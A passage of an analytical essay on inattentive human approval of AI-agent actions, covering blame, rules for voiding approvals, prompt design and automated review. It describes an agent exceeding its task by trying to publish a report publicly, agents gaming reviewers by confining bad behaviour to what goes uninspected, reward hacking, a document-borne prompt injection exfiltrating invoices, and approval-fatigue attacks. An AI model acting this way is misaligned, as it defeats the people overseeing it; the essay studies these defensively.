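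In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. A television show had been streaming on her phone, but her lawyers said she was only listening to it and had looked down at work messages on another device. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

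Uber reached a civil settlement with Herzberg's family, as Htin notes in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, so Chiodo and colleagues go too far when they write that the law failed to hold Uber accountable in any form. But a settlement doesn't establish who was at fault, and only the operator, whom Htin calls a "liability sponge", was convicted.

If the NTSB was right, Vasquez neglected the one task she was there to do, and Herzberg would probably have lived or been less badly hurt if Vasquez had done it. Vasquez was therefore more than a scapegoat. Uber's failures explain why nobody noticed or prevented her distraction, but blaming Uber for them doesn't necessarily make her less to blame.

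The test car kept moving while Vasquez looked down, but an agent at an approval gate stays paused while the reviewer looks away. The developer in the invented case had to press a key for the deletion to go ahead, and could have left the prompt unanswered. That makes the developer's lapse somewhat harder to excuse than a driver's, unless the employer had made waiting impractical.

### Lapses that the workload made predictable

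Some people think a reviewer shouldn't have to answer for a lapse that the workload made predictable. If a deployer sends someone 180 prompts in three hours and knows, or should know, that people stop reading under those conditions, it has in effect chosen to accept approvals of unread prompts. Htin argues that a regulator who requires a task that people can't reliably perform is effectively requiring them to breach their duty, and the same could be said of an employer.

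Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, adds that the causes of a reviewer's lapse can begin long before it happens. In his research, systems that gave people direct answers led them to rely on those answers more over time, and they later missed even obvious errors. A deployer that introduces an agent for speed may therefore be making its reviewers less likely to check the agent's work.

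If workload excuses every lapse, reviewers have less reason to pay attention. This argument has some merit. Spatola cites a Stanford analysis which found that explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, including that users have a meaningful incentive to scrutinise the system. Anthropic's testers had nothing at stake, so we can't conclude from their low catch rate that accountability makes no difference. Some reviewers also choose not to read what they approve.

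Blaming reviewers for inattentive approvals can only change behaviour they control, and habituation to repeated requests is partly unconscious. Punishment also gives reviewers a reason to hide lapses that the deployer needs to know about to fix the workload. US aviation regulators recognised this decades ago and limit penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations.

The argument from incentives also applies to deployers. If the reviewer takes the blame for every bad approval, the deployer has little reason to send fewer prompts. Htin approaches this with a classic test from negligence law, the Learned Hand formula. A party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution and

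B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss.

Suppose a proper check of a deletion costs $3 of the developer's time and has an 8% chance of preventing a mistake that would cost $50,000. The expected loss from skipping the check (P × L) is $4,000, far more than $3, so skipping it looks clearly negligent. But the developer can't know which prompt contains the deletion without looking at all of them, and reading 180 prompts at 20 seconds each takes an hour per session. If the employer spent one eight-hour day writing rules that removed 170 harmless prompts, the developer could read the remaining ten in under four minutes. After nine sessions, the developer would have saved more time than the employer spent.

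Htin also draws on the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's principle that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. In this example, that is clearly the employer, but it would be the developer if the prompts were already few and well marked.

Htin would require deployers to design the work around what people can do, for example by making reviewers record their own reasoning before they see the machine's answer. After an unexplained harm, a court would presume AI developers negligent unless they showed that they had followed a recognised technical standard. These duties fall on the right parties. But following such a standard would count as initial evidence of reasonable care, so Green's problem could return if companies adopt the paperwork without testing whether their reviewers catch anything.

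The victim can still be compensated if the reviewer is excused. In many legal systems, employers are generally liable for negligent acts that employees commit in the course of their work. We can therefore ask who should pay separately from who deserves blame. The table gives rough answers about blame for several versions of the developer's case.

| Circumstances of the unread approval | Reviewer's blame | Deployer's blame |
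|---|---|---|
| 180 prompts in three hours, at a pace the employer demanded | Slight | Heavy |
| The same prompts, with no pressure to answer quickly | Moderate | Moderate |
| Ten well-marked prompts, while the reviewer watches a film | Heavy | Slight, unless the employer knew about the habit |
| The reviewer had reported the overload and nothing changed | Very slight | Very heavy |

A reviewer who deserves little blame should still have to explain what happened. Explaining is a small burden for an honest reviewer, and the employer may learn from it that people had stopped reading by the 50th prompt. If the reviewer reports this and the employer keeps sending 180 prompts a session, the employer deserves most of the blame for the next deleted table.

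## Rules for deciding which approvals stand

A company that finds thousands of two-second approvals in its logs has to decide which ones it can still rely on. We devised the five rules below, drawing on the legal doctrines about sleeping lawyers and unread contracts. A company could adopt any of these rules as a policy.

- Under the record rule, every approval in the log counts, like a signature on an unread contract.
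- Under the threshold rule, an approval never counts if the reviewer gave it faster than a fixed time.
- Under the outcome rule, an approval fails only if an attentive reviewer would have refused the action, which is close to the Strickland test.
- Under the presumption rule, the company lists signs of inattention in advance and treats an approval that shows them as invalid, unless it has evidence that the reviewer did consider the action.
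- Under the audit rule, the company accepts or rejects a whole session of approvals on evidence such as planted errors.

### The developer's session under each rule

Under the record rule, all 180 of the developer's approvals count, and nobody has to investigate the 1.5 seconds. This protects anyone who relied on them. But it lets the company tell its customers that somebody reviewed the deletion.

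Rejecting approvals made in under 4.2 seconds, the point at which the earlier mixture model estimated a 50% chance of inattention, would invalidate the approval of the deletion. It would also invalidate about 108 of the 179 harmless approvals, many of them for test runs that needed only a glance. Repeating those reviews would waste the developer's time, because the tests have already run and nothing went wrong.

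The outcome rule lets the 179 harmless approvals stand, since an attentive reviewer would almost certainly have given them too. The approval of the deletion stands only if attentive reviewers would also have approved it. Finding that out takes a fresh review, so applying this rule to every approval would be too much work.

The result of the presumption rule depends on which signs of inattention the company has chosen. Suppose it presumes inattention when someone approves a hard-to-undo action in less time than they would need to read the words specific to that prompt. In the deletion prompt those words take about five seconds to read, so the approval is presumed invalid. The company could rebut this by showing that the developer had checked a minute earlier that nothing was using the table. A plan from that morning to delete an obsolete table would be weaker evidence, because it doesn't show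 that the developer checked which table the command named. Few of the 179 harmless actions are hard to undo, so the rule doesn't presume most of those approvals invalid.

The audit rule can't be applied to the invented case because the employer planted no errors. If the employer had planted some and the developer had missed most of them, all 180 approvals would fail, including any the developer gave after reading the prompt carefully. If the developer had caught most of them, the approval of the deletion would stand, even if that was the one prompt the developer ignored.

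### A numerical comparison

Suppose a company has 10,000 approvals from 100 sessions of equal length. In 60 careless sessions, the reviewer ignored 90% of the prompts they approved, and in 40 careful ones, 15%. That makes 6,000 inattentive approvals and 4,000 attentive ones, the same proportions as in the mixture model. We also assume that:

- decision times follow the mixture model, and the threshold is 4.2 seconds;
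- one proposed action in 1,000 is harmful, and attentive reviewers refuse 80% of harmful actions while inattentive ones refuse none;
- for the outcome rule, investigators can tell perfectly what an attentive reviewer would have done;
- for the presumption rule, the only sign is a decision time under 4.2 seconds, and the company rebuts the presumption for 70% of the attentive approvals it affects and, mistakenly, for 10% of the inattentive ones;
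- for the audit rule, each session contains five extra prompts with planted errors, and the session passes if the reviewer refuses at least two.

A careful reviewer has a 68% chance (0.85 × 0.8) of refusing each planted error, and a careless one has an 8% chance. About 96% of the careful sessions and 5% of the careless ones therefore pass. The last column of the table shows the results if reviewers learn about the threshold and wait until it has passed before giving half of their inattentive approvals.

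| Rule | Attentive approvals discarded | Inattentive approvals kept | Inattentive approvals kept if half wait out the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | 0 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Threshold | 160 | 120 | 3,060 |
| Outcome | 0 | 5,995 | 5,995 |
| Presumption | 50 | 710 | 3,350 |
| Audit | 700 | 870 | 870 |

The threshold rule looks best until reviewers adapt to it. Its initial advantage comes partly from our example, which uses two groups with quite different decision times and so favors any rule based on timing. The audit rule is less accurate at first but keeps its accuracy when reviewers change their timing. If it required three refusals out of five, it would keep only about 510 inattentive approvals but discard about 1,250 attentive ones.

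The outcome rule looks almost as bad as the record rule because the table counts a test run and a deletion equally. Of the 6,000 inattentive approvals, only about six were for harmful actions, and an attentive reviewer would have stopped about five of those. The outcome rule discards those five and keeps the rest. A company that wants to compensate people for preventable harm only needs to find those five.

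The rules also differ in how much work they create. The threshold rule invalidates about 6,040 approvals, far too many to review again. The presumption rule initially affects the same number. But if the company applied it only to actions that are hard to undo, and those made up 2% of the total, reviewers would have about 120 approvals to examine, which would take six hours at three minutes each.

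### Choosing a rule by purpose and reversibility

In their interviews and survey, Salerno and colleagues found that users care about whether they can undo an agent's action, as well as whether they allowed it. Reversibility matters for these rules because it changes the consequences of a mistake. If a command is still waiting to run, wrongly rejecting an approval from an attentive reviewer leads to only one more prompt, so the company can be strict. Once an irreversible action has run, the remaining questions are mostly about who should receive compensation and what the company may claim.

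| Purpose of the approval | The action is waiting or reversible | The action has run and is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| To give permission | Record rule, but ask again if in doubt | Record rule for outsiders who relied on it, otherwise what the user had understood |
| To check the action | Presumption rule, then a fresh review | Outcome rule, with doubts resolved against a company that kept no prompts |
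| To make someone answerable | Record rule | Record rule |
| To satisfy a review requirement | The requirement's own test, with the presumption rule if it demands attention | The same, plus notice to the person affected |

The audit rule is better suited to judging a review process than a single approval, so it isn't in the table. If a company wants to tell a customer or regulator that its reviewers catch dangerous actions, the right evidence is how often they catch errors planted as a test.

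We suggest that a company keep every approval as a record of who pressed the key, apply the presumption rule to a short list of actions that are hard to undo or that decide something about a person, and use the outcome rule for compensation. A fast answer would then be a reason to examine an approval, but not enough to invalidate it permanently. A company with several rules might pick the most convenient one after an accident, so it should write down which rule applies to which purpose before it switches the agent on. Customers should be able to see that document.

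### What to do with an invalid approval

The first remedy is a fresh review, preferably by someone who doesn't know the first reviewer's answer. The new review must cover the exact action that will run. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* describes a gate that ties each approval to the details the reviewer saw, so an agent can't get approval for one command and then run another.

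A company should usually wait for the fresh review before rolling back an action, because most actions approved unread are harmless and later work may depend on them. It can suspend a standing permission rule immediately, since doing so only adds a few extra prompts. The reviewer must also be able to act on the review's result, and Reid and colleagues list the authority to stop or roll back an agent's actions among their controls.

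A company needs to notify people outside it if an unread approval may have harmed them or affects their legal rights. For example, it should tell customers whose records disappeared and job applicants whose applications no recruiter read. It does not need to notify anyone about an unread approval of a test run.

A company should also stop counting invalid approvals as evidence of safety. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look like human control but provide little of it. It recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and organisational protection to judge independently. In our example, a company that reported 10,000 human reviews would overstate the total by 6,000. The share of planted errors its reviewers refused would be more informative than even the corrected figure.

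### How inattentive approvals could affect training

The last remedy is to keep invalid approvals out of the data used to train agents. Mitchell and colleagues argue that poor oversight could otherwise lead to worse oversight. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and often evaluate agents by how many tasks they complete or how rarely users disapprove. A tired reviewer approves quickly and accepts an explanation because it is fluent. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training can favour whatever made it easy, such as confident summaries, fewer interruptions, or simplified plans that people can skim. The next reviewer then has less reason to look closely and approves even more readily.

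Developers don't have to intend any of this. According to Mitchell and colleagues, it can happen whenever user approval stops being a good measure of what the developer wants, which is correct actions that somebody has scrutinised. They connect it to reward hacking, in which a system learns to score well without doing what its designers intended. They also raise the more serious possibility that an agent could predict what a reviewer is unlikely to inspect and confine its problematic behaviour to those areas.

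In the sessions that produced the 10,000 approvals above, reviewers approved seven of about ten harmful actions. A model trained on all the answers would learn from data in which most harmful actions are labeled "acceptable". Without the inattentive answers, only four harmful actions remain, and reviewers refused about three of those.

The argument is plausible, but it comes from a position paper that doesn't demonstrate the whole loop in a working agent. Its best support is research on chatbots, which found that people preferred and trusted models that flattered them. The loop also requires developers to train on approvals or something closely related. Mitchell and colleagues mention a shift towards feedback from AI systems, which would make human approvals matter less unless those systems were trained on the same approvals.

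Still, a developer with thousands of examples loses little by excluding doubtful approvals from training, even if 160 of them were attentive. A threshold too strict for judging reviewers fairly is therefore acceptable for filtering training data. Mitchell and colleagues also propose checking whether an agent's style changes as its reviewers tire, for instance by becoming more confident or easier to skim.

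### Fewer and better prompts

It is better to prevent inattentive approvals than to sort them afterwards, and the most common advice is to ask reviewers less often. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends letting agents read data without approval, requiring one reviewer for low-risk changes, and setting stricter requirements for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. If nobody answers in time, the system should usually block the action. AWS also warns against standing rules that cover every future operation of a given type.

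Fewer prompts may also make an agent harder to attack. Turan simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones to wear out the reviewer. When the automated guard escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When it escalated 26%, the attack didn't work until there were about 100 harmless actions. These figures follow from his assumptions about fatigue, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind researchers expect attacks designed to cause approval fatigue.

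In Yan's experiment, however, standing rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 without improving protection. The share of out-of-task actions blocked was about 20 percentage points lower among people who used the rules than among people who answered every prompt. The rules also didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time people spent writing them.

Checking an agent's work at well-chosen points can save time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people monitor agents and repair their mistakes, checking either only at the end of a task or at intermediate points that a mathematical model chose. The intermediate checks cut average completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred them. However, the study measured efficiency, and participants corrected ordinary errors rather than deciding whether to allow dangerous actions.

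*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* provides the best evidence on the content of approval prompts. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, so a reviewer who sees only the request has no reason to refuse.

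Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four types of prompt.

| What the prompt contained | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
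| The same facts, linked into a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The likelihood ratio used earlier implies that an approval cuts the odds of harm to about 60% of their starting value when reviewers see the short description, and to 28% when they see the linked statement. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Linking the facts had an uncertain additional benefit, which disappeared for violations that depended on several connected steps. Unsafe requests were also far more common than in real work, which probably kept people alert.

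Prompts with more information take longer to read. At 33.2 seconds each, the developer's 180 prompts would take about 100 minutes, while ten would take less than six minutes. A company that adds information without removing prompts may just give reviewers more text to skip.

### Automated review with people behind it

Automated review can remove many of those prompts, and Anthropic's classifier did much better than its human testers. In Anthropic's example of how this should work, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload of the same report to an internal drive failed. The classifier blocked the attempt and prompted the user for a decision, so the user had one unusual question to answer instead of dozens of routine ones.

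A person can approve an action despite a correct warning. Yan's participants approved almost half of the actions outside the task that the automated reviewer had passed to them. If a company never wants an action to happen, it should block it outright instead of asking for approval. Anthropic does this with "hard denies", which cover actions such as sending a company's secrets to an outside destination. A user can run such an action only by leaving the automatic mode or typing the command personally.

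Automated reviewers can also fail to check what they approve. In Lijo's experiment, a model that checked financial briefs looked up either none of the nine figures or all of them in 96% of reviews. It switched between the two when the stated error rate was somewhere between 2% and 5%. A company that tells its automated reviewer that dangerous actions are rare may therefore get a reviewer that doesn't check for them. Companies can test for this too by planting errors.

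### A second reviewer

Hospitals have used second reviewers for decades, and many require two nurses to check certain medicines. A classic study, described in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two nurses and 2.98 with one, but the researchers questioned whether the difference mattered clinically. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors or harm.

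The second check often isn't independent. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, point out that a record of two checks doesn't show that both nurses thought about the medicine. Each nurse can also be less attentive because the other shares responsibility, and junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague.

Even independent checks have mixed results. In *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?* (2026), a randomised trial with simulated medication rounds, a second check helped experienced nurses detect errors but didn't help nurses early in their careers. The second check added about five minutes per set of medicines. For approval gates, this suggests choosing a second reviewer who knows databases over one who is just available.

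A second reviewer may also put in less effort if the first one seems reliable. Psychologists call this social loafing, and *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* cites earlier research in which it was more likely when partners performed well. A person who reviews only what an excellent classifier has already cleared is in a similar position. Companies should at least hide the first answer from the second reviewer and reserve double review for actions such as deleting live data.

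### Rotation, required reasons and the next routine

Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers between tasks, enforcing breaks, and having people regularly do the underlying work without AI. They also want reviewers to be people who don't benefit when the agent's work is approved. Reid and colleagues would set a maximum workload for each reviewer. If the queue exceeds it, the system would have to slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more people. The older experiments on breaks support some of these recommendations, but neither paper tests them at an approval gate.

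Another proposal is to make reviewers explain their decisions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes recording reviewers' judgements before they see the machine's recommendation and tracking how often the two disagree. This works for a recruiter, who can assess an application before seeing the agent's score. It is harder with a command, because the reviewer has nothing to judge until the agent proposes it. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest asking questions such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" for high-stakes actions.

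The main objection to all of these measures is that people can get used to them. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes hospital wards where two nurses had to sign for each medicine, and the second check had become "performative at best". One nurse asked why they should repeat the whole process for a dose that hadn't changed in three shifts. A developer who has approved the same test command 50 times could reasonably ask the same thing, and reviewers who had to type a comment would soon type "looks fine" every time.

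This objection is strong against adding friction everywhere, but weaker against adding it in a few places. The nurse was complaining about repeated checks of something familiar, and a deletion in a live database shouldn't be familiar. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that checking must take less effort than accepting without thought, which is difficult when accepting takes one keypress. But a company can make blind acceptance harder and checking easier.

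For the few actions that are hard to undo, we suggest asking a question that the reviewer can answer only by looking at the details. The deletion prompt could ask how many customer records the table contains, with the answer one click away. A developer who expected an empty test table and found 40,000 customers would probably stop. Some reviewers will eventually learn to copy the number without thinking, so the company should plant a few deletion requests that ought to be rejected, and drop the question if reviewers answer it correctly but approve those requests anyway.
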